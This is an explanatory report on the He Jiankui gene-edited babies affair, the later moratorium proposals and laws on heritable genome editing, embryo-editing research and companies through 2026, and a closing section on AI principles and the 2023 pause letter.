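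The summit's second condition was much vaguer. The committee did not explain whose consensus would count, how anyone would measure it, or who would announce that society had reached it. It noted that all nations share the human genome but that each has authority within its own borders, so a government could reasonably have claimed that agreement among its own citizens was enough. The condition also applied to each proposed application separately, so a scientist could argue that preventing a feared disease already had public support.

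The committee said that no proposed use met its conditions in 2015, but it also wanted scientists to revisit the question regularly. In February 2017 an expert committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". When Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had worked on the committee's report, later asked He Jiankui about its principles, he replied, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

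The vague wording gave He Jiankui a defence, but it probably didn't mislead him. In January 2017 he told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do it.

### The experiment

HIV usually enters immune cells by attaching to a protein on their surface called CCR5. Some people, mostly of European descent, inherit a version of the CCR5 gene that lacks 32 base pairs, and those with two copies resist most strains of the virus. He Jiankui planned to disable the gene in embryos so that the children, and eventually their descendants, would be resistant too.

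He recruited eight couples with the help of Baihualin, an AIDS support group in Beijing. In each couple the husband had HIV and the wife did not. China's rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so some of the couples may have joined because they saw no other way to get IVF.

Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes a filmed meeting on 10 June 2017, at which two couples spent 50 minutes going through the consent forms with He Jiankui and a colleague. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Making sense of it all* that the form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. It mentioned that the editing might miss its target but did not explain how this could affect a child. They also found that He Jiankui had hidden from the couples his stake in genetic testing companies.

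The evidence on whether the experiment had ethical approval is contradictory. In March 2017 He Jiankui submitted an application to HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen, promising babies resistant to HIV, smallpox and cholera. The application carried the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee, and the committee's chairman had once been a director of He's sequencing company. After the news broke, the hospital denied that the committee had ever met to discuss the application and suggested that the signatures were forged.

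The team protected the children from their fathers' HIV by washing the virus out of the sperm before fertilisation, a method that clinics had used safely for almost two decades. The edit could at best protect a child from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. He Jiankui answered that people with HIV suffered severe discrimination in China and wanted to spare their children. Jeanne O'Brien, an American fertility doctor, asked whether this was "a genetic treatment for a social problem".

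Twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. *Gene-edited babies* (Wang and Yang, 2019) analysed the data he presented the next month. The edits had changed both of Nana's copies of the gene but only one of Lulu's, and neither girl had the 32-base-pair deletion that occurs naturally. Lulu's altered copy had lost 15 base pairs. Cells read genes three bases at a time, so this loss would remove five amino acids from the protein and leave the rest unchanged. The protein might still work. Even if it did not, Lulu's other copy was normal, so she could still catch HIV.

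Nana's edits were new too, and nobody had tested whether they blocked HIV. Fyodor Urnov, who had co-written the *Nature* comment with Lanphier, pointed out that the team could have made the same edits in immune cells in the laboratory and exposed the cells to HIV. Instead, the team planned to test the twins' blood after birth. Disabling CCR5 may also be harmful, since mice without the gene are more vulnerable to some other viruses.

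The twins may also be mosaic, with different edits in different cells. MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019) included excerpts from He Jiankui's manuscript, which no journal had accepted. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw overlapping signals in the DNA readings and took them as clear evidence of mosaicism. Wang and Yang saw only two versions of the gene in each girl's results but thought the data were too incomplete to be sure. The team reported a single off-target edit, but it couldn't have ruled out others before the pregnancy because the cells it removed for testing did not become part of the twins.

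### Why nobody stopped it

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist whom He Jiankui had hired, later counted about sixty outsiders who had known of the plan or suspected it. Several had objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong. "I left it at that, assuming that I had dissuaded him," Porteus told Science. William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, hoped a friendly relationship would slow He Jiankui down. Neither knew that the team had already put an edited embryo into a woman's womb, without success.

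Others learned in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the sequencing company, replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk without meeting a real medical need, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." He Jiankui had once worked in the laboratory of Stephen Quake, who said he had advised him against the project and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. When Quake learned of the pregnancy, he wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut of wrongdoing but did not publish the details of its review.

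Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that He Jiankui's confidants defended their silence by saying they were unsure what he really intended. Chen and colleagues add that scientists expect private correspondence to stay private, that they risk their reputations by reporting colleagues, and that they had no obvious body to tell about an experiment in another country. They argue that scientists nevertheless have a professional duty to report serious misconduct, and that those who kept quiet were complicit to some degree.

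This seems fair to people who knew about the pregnancy, but it is harsh on those who had heard only of a plan and believed they had talked him out of it. Yet these people had the best chance to prevent the twins' births, because that pregnancy had probably not begun in January 2018. A warning in April would have come too late for the twins but might have prevented the later pregnancy that produced a third child.

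The 2015 summit committee had asked for an international forum to discuss clinical uses, but it gave nobody the job of looking for violations and did not tell scientists what to do if they heard of one. The pause on recombinant DNA had no inspectors either, but it was short and the field was small. The norm on embryo editing had no end date, and the technique was simple enough for a fertility clinic to use.

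A stricter norm would still have depended on enforcement. Tetsuya Ishii, a Japanese bioethicist, found in 2014 that 29 of the 39 countries he reviewed had laws or guidelines against germline editing. The next year he warned that China did not strictly enforce similar rules, such as those against choosing a baby's sex by ultrasound.

He Jiankui's attempt to publish exposed him. *Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials, so on 8 November 2018, after the twins were born, he added his to a Chinese public registry. A reporter found the entry. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) recounts how the magazine broke the story on 25 November and how *Nature* dropped the manuscript the next day. A journalist had also revealed the 1977 breach of the recombinant DNA rules in San Francisco.

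Journals can enforce a norm only on people who want scientific credit, and a clinic that sells embryo editing would not need journals. In August 2018, He Jiankui met John Zhang, who runs a large fertility centre in New York, to discuss opening such a clinic together in China. Zhang confirmed that they had discussed this but denied any part in creating the twins.

### Condemnation, prison and new laws

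He Jiankui presented his data on 28 November at a second international summit, in Hong Kong, where he also revealed that another woman was pregnant. Baltimore told the audience there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". More than 100 Chinese scientists had already signed a statement calling the research "crazy". The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had at first celebrated the work as a historic breakthrough but quickly deleted the article.

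The summit's organisers judged the risks too great for clinical trials but thought it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. In March 2019, other prominent scientists who wanted to go more slowly called for a global moratorium.

Investigators in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged ethics papers and evaded supervision. They also found that his team had other people take the participants' blood tests to get around the ban on fertility treatment for people with HIV. They published no supporting documents.

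On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported the verdict and confirmed that three edited babies had been born. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, one of his two co-defendants received two years and the other a suspended sentence of eighteen months. All three pleaded guilty.

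He Jiankui was convicted of practising medicine without a licence. China had no law specifically against creating an edited baby. Its 2003 ethical guidelines ruled out implanting edited embryos but had no legal force. Prosecutors might have found it harder to convict a licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing.

China has since closed this gap. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that changes to the Civil Code and the Criminal Law now prohibit implanting edited human embryos in people or animals. Offenders can go to prison for up to seven years. The government approved a national science and technology ethics committee in 2019, and in 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that again ruled out clinical research on heritable editing.

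Zou and colleagues still see weaknesses, including that several agencies have overlapping responsibilities and that patients and the public have little say in the rules. Longer prison sentences may deter people, but they don't make a secret pregnancy easier to detect. A World Health Organization panel tried to address that problem in 2019 by proposing an international registry of gene-editing experiments, with journals refusing papers from unregistered projects.

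### The children and He Jiankui's later work

The team had planned to monitor the twins' health for 18 years and pay for their insurance. The authorities reportedly seized the laboratory and its data in December 2018, and a year later Chinese censors were removing social media posts that asked what had happened to the girls. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and has told journalists that all three children are healthy and living with their parents. No independent scientists have published an examination confirming this or showing which edits the children carry. Some experts think the families should be left alone and that the twins may be better off never learning about the experiment.

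He Jiankui set up a new laboratory in Beijing, where he said he would develop a somatic gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. But in 2023 he also proposed laboratory experiments to edit embryos, using a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's disease. He said he would not start a pregnancy. Like the CCR5 edit, this edit was meant to prevent a disease that the embryo did not have.

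### A lone rule-breaker or a permissive culture?

The Guangdong investigators blamed He Jiankui alone, saying he had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". *Nature*'s editors also accused him of going rogue. George Church, the Harvard geneticist, disagreed, noting that He had "an awful lot of company" for a rogue.

The Chinese state had helped He Jiankui's career. He reportedly started his sequencing company with $6 million from a Shenzhen government programme, and the central government chose him for an elite talent scheme. In 2017 state television celebrated his gene-sequencing machine. Chen and colleagues argue that China rewarded researchers for achieving "world firsts" while treating ethics as secondary, and that its ethics committees sometimes existed only for show. On their account he expected praise, and the *People's Daily*'s first reaction suggests he had reason to.

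Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian at Arizona State University and William Hurlbut's son, puts more of the blame on the leaders of international science. In his view, the 2017 report failed to set a clear enough limit and repeated Asilomar's mistake of letting a small elite group decide how to govern research. Calling He Jiankui a rogue, he argues, lets those leaders avoid examining their own part.

Richard Hynes, who co-wrote the report, replied that He Jiankui had ignored its strict criteria. Charo doubted that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. The dates partly support Hynes and Charo, since the investigators found that He Jiankui had begun assembling his team in June 2016, about eight months before the report came out. He Jiankui may still have used the report to reassure himself and others.

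Other Chinese laboratories were editing embryos and competing for the same rewards, but none is known to have started a pregnancy, so culture alone can't explain why He Jiankui did. If the investigators were right about the forged papers and substitute blood tests, he knew that the rules forbade what he was doing. Their account needs some caution, because provincial officials had an interest in blaming him instead of the institutions that had supported him.

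The most plausible explanation combines He Jiankui's own misconduct with the conditions he worked in. Funding and prestige made a reckless attempt more likely, and weak oversight and silent colleagues made it easier to complete, but he chose to deceive people. If this is right, removing one offender would leave much of the danger in place.

A recent case partly supports that worry. McCarthy (2026), in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, reported in July that a leading Shanghai medical school was investigating the death of a young girl in an experimental trial at its affiliated hospital. According to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*, she had died the previous year after treatment for a non-life-threatening condition. The trial treated a patient and did not edit embryos, and one case can't show how common such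 conduct is.

Deaths of this kind have also happened outside China. Jesse Gelsinger, an American teenager, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. In July 2017, the month after he held his first consent meeting, He Jiankui ended a talk in New York with a slide about Gelsinger and warned that "a single case of failure may kill the entire field".

### Did the affair change public opinion?

No survey seems to have asked the same people, or even the same questions, before and after November 2018. The closest comparison is between two American polls. In the Pew survey from that spring, 72% accepted changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth. In December, a few weeks after the news, an AP-NORC poll found about seven in ten in favour of editing embryos to prevent a fatal inherited disease. Because the wording differed, the polls could have missed a modest change in support,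 but they would have shown a collapse.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 report by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University, which found that more than 60% of the Chinese public supported gene editing to treat adults and children, while nearly 70% did not support it for purposes such as raising IQ. Without an earlier survey for comparison, the report can't show whether the affair changed public opinion. The affair did change what Chinese scholars wrote about. Zou and colleagues counted fewer than 10 Chinese articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015, and 205 in 2019.

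Lanphier's group had predicted that a scandal over embryos would set back the treatment of patients. Some CRISPR researchers in China reported that the affair had affected their work. But in December 2023, five years after the twins' birth, American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease. The affair triggered responses from scientists, prosecutors and lawmakers, aimed mainly at heritable editing.

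## Calls for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, 2019 to 2026

In March 2019, less than four months after He Jiankui announced the twins' birth, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a moratorium on creating edited children. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Feng Zhang and colleagues (2019) argued that the 2015 summit had set conditions for clinical use, but that nobody had since created a way for countries to discuss whether to allow it. Several signatories had helped invent the tools, including Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who helped turn CRISPR into an editing method, and David Liu, whose laboratory developed a gentler version called base editing.

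The 2019 proposal for a moratorium was aimed at governments, as Funk reported in *Top Scientists Call for Moratorium Blocking Gene-Edited Babies; Critics Want Action* (2019). The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had instead asked scientists to hold back.

### The 2019 proposal

Lander and colleagues wanted each government to commit itself voluntarily to the following steps:

1. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, it would allow no clinical use of germline editing at all.
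2. After that it could decide for itself. If it wanted to allow a particular use, it would first give public notice and spend perhaps two years consulting other countries.
3. It would then evaluate in public whether the technical, medical and ethical case justified that use.
4. It would also have to find broad agreement in its own society, both on editing the germline at all and on the use in question.

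A government could also keep prohibiting all heritable genome editing. Lander and colleagues relied on openness rather than a treaty or penalties. A country that wanted to go ahead would first have to tell the others and defend its reasons.

The 2015 summit had left open whose consensus counted. Under the proposal, each government would judge opinion in its own country, as governments do on other divisive subjects. How governments should measure agreement remained unclear.

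Marcy Darnovsky, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group critical of heritable editing, called the proposed moratorium "a welcome and much-needed first step" in the group's *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*. NIH leaders also supported the moratorium.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize with Charpentier for CRISPR, did not sign. She thought the proposal mostly repeated what scientists had been saying for years, and worried that a moratorium would lead people to hide plans she wanted them to discuss openly. By December 2019 she was arguing in *Science* that moratoria were no longer strong enough and that governments needed to write regulations. Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit committee, disliked the word "moratorium" because people associated it with rigid rules.

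Others doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, the one person known to have carried out heritable genome editing in humans. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* pointed out that he had acted in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. That is a good objection to another declaration by scientists, but it is less convincing against a commitment by governments, because China had no law against what he did, and a Chinese government that had committed to a moratorium would have had a reason to pass such a law.

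Some critics also feared that a moratorium would be hard to lift. The five-year limit was meant to prevent this, but even after it expired, the requirement for broad agreement could block a use for as long as a large minority objected to it.

No government adopted the scheme. If governments had done so in 2019, the five years would have ended in 2024.

### Why the 2020 and 2021 reports proposed something else

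The American academies and Britain's Royal Society were already setting up an international commission to define a responsible route from the laboratory to the clinic if a country chose to allow one. The commission was not asked whether any country should allow one, so it had little occasion to recommend or reject a moratorium.

The commission's report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), nonetheless amounted to a temporary halt. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make precise changes in human embryos without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It also said the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases and to couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child by other means, and that editors should only change the faulty gene to a version common in healthy people. He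 Jiankui's experiment would have met none of these conditions.

Very few couples would qualify. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who are almost certain to pass a disorder to every embryo. The commission estimated that India might have up to 200 couples in this position for the blood disease beta thalassaemia, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands for sickle cell disease. Most other at-risk couples can use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo.

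The World Health Organization (WHO) had formed its own committee in response to the He affair. In March 2019 the committee said that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible at that time, but its co-chair, Margaret Hamburg, told reporters that a vague moratorium was not the answer. The committee's job was to design oversight for all human genome editing, including the somatic treatments that nobody wanted to stop. That July the WHO's director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further clinical work on the germline until they had properly considered its implications.

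The committee's 2021 reports concentrated on ways to detect and discourage misconduct. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, a study of African policy, lists their main proposals, which include the registry that the committee had already suggested in 2019, national oversight, and a confidential way to report malpractice, which He Jiankui's confidants could have used. The committee also wanted a review after three years, but the WHO had published none by the end of 2025.

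These bodies and Lander's group disagreed mainly about the order of decisions. Lander and colleagues wanted countries to stop, then debate whether to continue. The commission described what safe use would require and left the debate to each country. Its approach gives regulators firm grounds for refusing a bad application, but it can also make clinical use look like a technical problem that somebody will eventually solve.

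### What the law prohibits

None of these documents has legal force. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, a legal analysis from June 2026, found no comprehensive global treaty on genome editing, only statements and guidance that depend on national governments to implement them.

Many governments had acted on their own. In 2020 Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing. Five of these, including the United Arab Emirates, allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. About 30 European countries have ratified a 1997 Council of Europe convention that forbids it. Britain has not ratified the convention, but it is a crime there to put an edited embryo into a woman's womb, and the University of Cambridge confirmed in June 2026 that clinical use was still illegal. China's newer criminal penalties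 are among the few national bans that clearly respond to the He affair.

Such a rule can be uncertain, as it was in South Africa. The country's 2024 research ethics guidelines discussed conditions for heritable editing, and lawyers disagreed about whether an older health law already prohibited it. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (2025), a study of that dispute, argues that people in such disputes often interpret, or misinterpret, legal texts to advance a political position.

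The United States restricts heritable genome editing indirectly, through a clause of about a hundred words in the annual spending law. A company that wants to test a new medical product on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may start 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Since late 2015, the clause has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable change. The agency must treat the application as if it never arrived, so the waiting period never begins. The clause also blocks the mitochondrial technique that Britain allows.

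Congress has to renew this clause every year. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft spending bill, but the full committee put it back the next month. In April 2026 Undark described the clause as still in force. That budget year ended on 30 September. To continue after that, the clause needed a new spending law that included it or a stopgap law, which normally extends existing conditions. Ben Hurlbut, the Arizona State historian who criticised scientific leaders over the He affair, thinks the clause has "held a line" and allowed time for debate.

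Patents are a less familiar restriction. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, another newer method, and told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them for human germline modification. Universities and other non-profits don't need a written licence for their own research, but a company would need one for its products.

### The gene therapy industry asks for ten years

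In May 2025, three organisations representing companies, scientists and doctors in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium: the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy. They also asked governments to strengthen their bans, funders and universities to deny rewards to researchers who broke the rules, and suppliers to restrict access to the equipment and materials needed (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). This went further than Lander's proposal, which had asked only for promises.

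These organisations have an interest in the outcome. The Alliance has more than 400 members, many of them companies developing somatic treatments. David Barrett, who ran the American society, said there was "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing when gene therapy could treat serious diseases. The society's members sell products that often cost millions of dollars per patient. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

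Fear of competition is probably not their main motive, though. Few couples need embryo editing, so it would take few patients away from somatic treatments, and embryo screening already prevents many more cases of the same diseases. The organisations worry more openly about their reputation. They warned that premature embryo editing could damage the credibility of genetic medicine as a whole. Lanphier, who ran a somatic-editing company, had made the same argument ten years earlier.

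They may be right about safety despite their interest. Dieter Egli, a Columbia University geneticist whose embryo research has support from companies that might profit from it, also says clinical use is unsafe for now. Because his incentives are opposite to theirs, their agreement is better evidence than either side's statement alone.

The choice of ten years is harder to defend. Bruce Levine, a past president of the International Society, said scientists lacked the tools to make germline editing safe "for at least the next 10 years". But in an editorial published the same month, the three organisations estimated that research to understand the risks fully would take much more than a decade, so by their own estimate the moratorium would end too early.

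They seem to have noticed the problem. In November 2025, after press reports about new embryo-editing companies, they repeated their call in the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. This time they wanted heritable editing to stay off-limits until there was a compelling medical justification, strong governance and safety data across several generations, first from monkeys or other primates. Macaques take several years to mature, so following a few generations could take more than a decade.

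Smith and Tim Hunt, the Alliance's chief executive, restated the call in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026). They argued against heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years" and said society must first reach a consensus. Read literally, the ten-year period moves the earliest end from 2035 to 2036. These conditions still fit the definition of a moratorium, but they are so demanding that they could keep the halt in place indefinitely.

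### Who should set the questions

The three organisations had invited religious leaders, ethicists and patients to the conference that led to their call. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a network that held its own international summit in May 2025, believes this kind of consultation starts too late. Its founders, including Hurlbut and the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff, have argued for years that the public should help decide which questions to ask, not just comment on questions scientists have already chosen. Experts who ask when embryo editing will be safe enough have already assumed that people want it once it is safe.

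Hurlbut thinks the most likely uses involve social pressure more than disease. He gives the example, reported in Undark, of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and can change a future child's skin colour. The parent might find the idea abhorrent and still feel obliged to do it. A safety trial could not establish whether this should be allowed, and leaving the choice to individual parents would create the pressure that Hurlbut fears.

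The choice of question also affects what polls appear to show. When Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, announced in June 2025 that he wanted to invest in embryo editing, he cited a 20-country Pew survey that showed wide support for treating serious diseases in babies. But in the same survey, majorities in 16 countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Sam Riedijk, a Dutch medical psychologist, and her colleagues reviewed a decade of studies of public views on germline editing. They found that participants tended to be white and highly educated, and that researchers often asked people which uses they accepted but not what values lay behind their answers.

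A practical weakness of the Observatory's approach is that someone still has to decide when the public has deliberated enough, and a government under pressure from companies may not wait. Lander's proposal at least specified who would make the decision and in what order.

### The embryo experiments of June 2026

A halt justified mainly by safety becomes harder to defend as the technology improves. Egli had earlier supplied some of the best evidence that embryo editing was dangerous. In 2020 he used CRISPR on human embryos to try to repair a mutation that causes hereditary blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost the whole chromosome carrying the mutation. CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and early embryos are bad at repairing such breaks.

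Base editing chemically changes a single letter of DNA and nicks only one strand. On 1 June 2026 Egli's team released a preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The team targeted PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes for fetal haemoglobin, because these genes were well studied. The embryos had no disease to correct, and nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

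The researchers examined 77 cells from 13 embryos that had received the editor as a protein. Both copies of PCSK9 carried the intended change in 61% of the cells, one copy did in 23%, and neither did in 16%. When they compared the two methods at the same sites, every test for the target DNA produced a fragment of normal length after base editing, but more than a third produced no fragment after CRISPR, which suggests lost or badly broken chromosomes.

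Two serious problems remained. None of the 19 embryos that received the editor as RNA developed beyond the first few cell divisions, whereas 8 of the 25 that received it as a protein grew for several days. Seven of the nine embryos checked for mosaicism were mosaic at PCSK9, meaning their cells carried different versions of the gene. A fertilised egg has already copied its chromosomes by the time of injection, so the editor has to change four copies of the gene. If it misses one, the embryo's cells will differ. A clinic can safely test only a few cells, so it could approve an embryo whose other cells carry the wrong edit.

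The preprint had reported no large deletions, but the results looked less reassuring in the final version, which *Nature* published on 9 September. Columbia's announcement, reprinted as AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026), said that large deletions occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. In some experiments the edit reached every cell, but the editing tool also made unpredictable changes elsewhere. Egli concluded that it was "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients, and hoped the findings would discourage anyone from trying.

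A team led by Kathy Niakan at the University of Cambridge also published embryo experiments in June. They used base editing to disable the gene NANOG and found that the embryos could not form the cells that later become the body. *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* reported that the method avoided some of the DNA damage that CRISPR causes. The team let the embryos grow for at most six and a half days.

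The British team worked under a licence from the national fertility regulator, funded mainly by the Wellcome foundation and public and charitable research funders. The American team could not use federal money. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, its funders included a Czech research institute, the New York Stem Cell Foundation and Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos. Egli said that university committees had reviewed the work and that an independent ethicist had assessed the process, but American law doesn't require such reviews for privately funded embryo research.

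Zimmer reported that Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, will support the next stage of the research. Its chief clinical officer, Nathan Treff, co-authored the preprint. The researchers plan to test base editing on embryos of about 100 cells, when clinics usually screen them. Waiting until then could let a clinic edit only the embryos that need it, but the editor would have to succeed in far more cells.

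Alexis Komor, a scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that Egli's team might have broken it. If such an agreement existed, it was stricter than the published ones, because the 2015 summit committee and Lander's group both allowed laboratory research. Scientists in China had used base editing on embryos since 2017. Komor was mainly worried that other scientists would accept the Columbia study and that enhancement would follow. Egli replied that the toxicity his team had found could not be justified without a medical need.

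Enhancing intelligence by editing embryos is a distant prospect. Egli guesses that scientists might manage to edit three to five genes in one embryo, but far more genes than that influence intelligence.

### The companies and their investors

Preventive launched in 2025 with $30 million, the largest known investment in edited babies, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). The company, a public-benefit corporation that aims to benefit society as well as make a profit, says it wants to find out whether the newest editing tools can safely correct devastating genetic conditions. Piquard (2026) wrote in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that Harrington believes such editing, if safe, could be one of the most important health technologies of the century.

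The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was working towards a first edited baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive denied this and said it was doing only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

Armstrong has said publicly that he invested in Preventive. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s Plausible Path to the Designer Baby Business* also names Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his husband as backers. Armstrong runs a cryptocurrency company, so reports that AI executives are funding edited babies appear to be based on Altman alone. A personal investment by Altman would not make OpenAI a participant.

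Some people connect heritable genome editing with AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering, told Undark that AI was "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and hoped that a more intelligent generation might prevent this. In June 2025 the non-profit brought about 100 scientists, investors and others to a meeting in Berkeley, California.

Cathy Tie's company, Origin Genomics, has promised to work only in the United States, within the law and under independent ethics oversight. Stein reported that it was testing its technology on cells in New York in September 2026. Because the budget clause blocks American trials, Congress would have to change the law before Origin could sell edited pregnancies without breaking this promise. Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, said it was campaigning for such a change.

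The medical market may be too small to support these companies. Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of another start-up, told the Berkeley meeting that curing diseases this way had little benefit because parents could nearly always screen their embryos instead. His slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Supporters of the moratorium also argue that the medical need is small. If they and Berry are right, promises to treat only serious diseases will come under commercial pressure as soon as the technology works.

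### Did the calls change anything?

Nobody is known to have created another edited baby since He Jiankui's third. This is weak evidence that the calls for a moratorium had any influence, because most countries already prohibited creating one and Egli's experiments had shown how badly CRISPR damaged embryos. A sensible company might have waited for those reasons alone.

Russia provides better evidence. In June 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, first to prevent HIV infection and later to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's rules were unclear. That October the Russian health ministry said clinical use would be premature and sided with the WHO's position. Rebrikov is not known to have started a pregnancy. The WHO's position had no legal force but seems to have helped the government refuse, although the ministry might have refused anyway.

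The companies' conduct suggests that the law constrains them more than the statements do. Manhattan Genomics campaigned against the budget clause, which dates from 2015 and so was not a result of the 2019 proposal. But Preventive's denial and Origin's promises suggest that companies want to look responsible, perhaps because investors, scientists and future customers would otherwise stay away. The evidence that the moratorium calls had influence would be much stronger if records showed an investor or clinic turning down a project because of them, or a legislature citing them when it passed or renewed a ban.

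Some experts still consider the existing rules inadequate. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (October 2026) reported that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, had called for standards backed by credible international oversight.

The hardest test of companies' restraint would come in a country that allowed heritable editing, once the method worked well enough to attract parents. If companies still held back there, the law and the technical risks could not explain why. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That same month, Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients.

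## AI scientists and companies: principles, pause letters and self-imposed delays

Scientists led the calls for restraint over embryo editing, and most of the companies that wanted to sell it came later. In AI, many of the people asking for restraint build the technology, invest in it or run the companies that sell it. They have also borrowed openly from the biologists and met at the conference centre the biologists had used.

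### Asilomar again, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited more than 100 AI researchers, entrepreneurs, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a two-and-a-half-day meeting at Asilomar. The organisers kept only the 23 proposed principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Thousands of people later signed them, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind.

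One of the principles urged developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety in a race, and another called for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves, but none asked anyone to stop anything. California's legislature endorsed all 23 in 2018, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the signatories followed them. Some would have been hard to check anyway. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) mentions one that called for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers but did not explain what would make it healthy.

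Berg's group of biologists asked for a halt in 1974 and then held a conference to decide how to end it. The AI researchers held their conference first, and the institute asked for a halt six years later.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. About a week later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, along with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

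The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The signatories cited the restrictions on human cloning and germline modification as evidence that society could hold back a dangerous technology. However, these are poor precedents for a six-month pause in a competitive industry, because most of those restrictions had no end date and few people had wanted what they prohibited.

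No major company announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the letter lacked technical detail and that his company was not training GPT-5 at the time. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter and announced it publicly that July, before the six-month pause would have ended.

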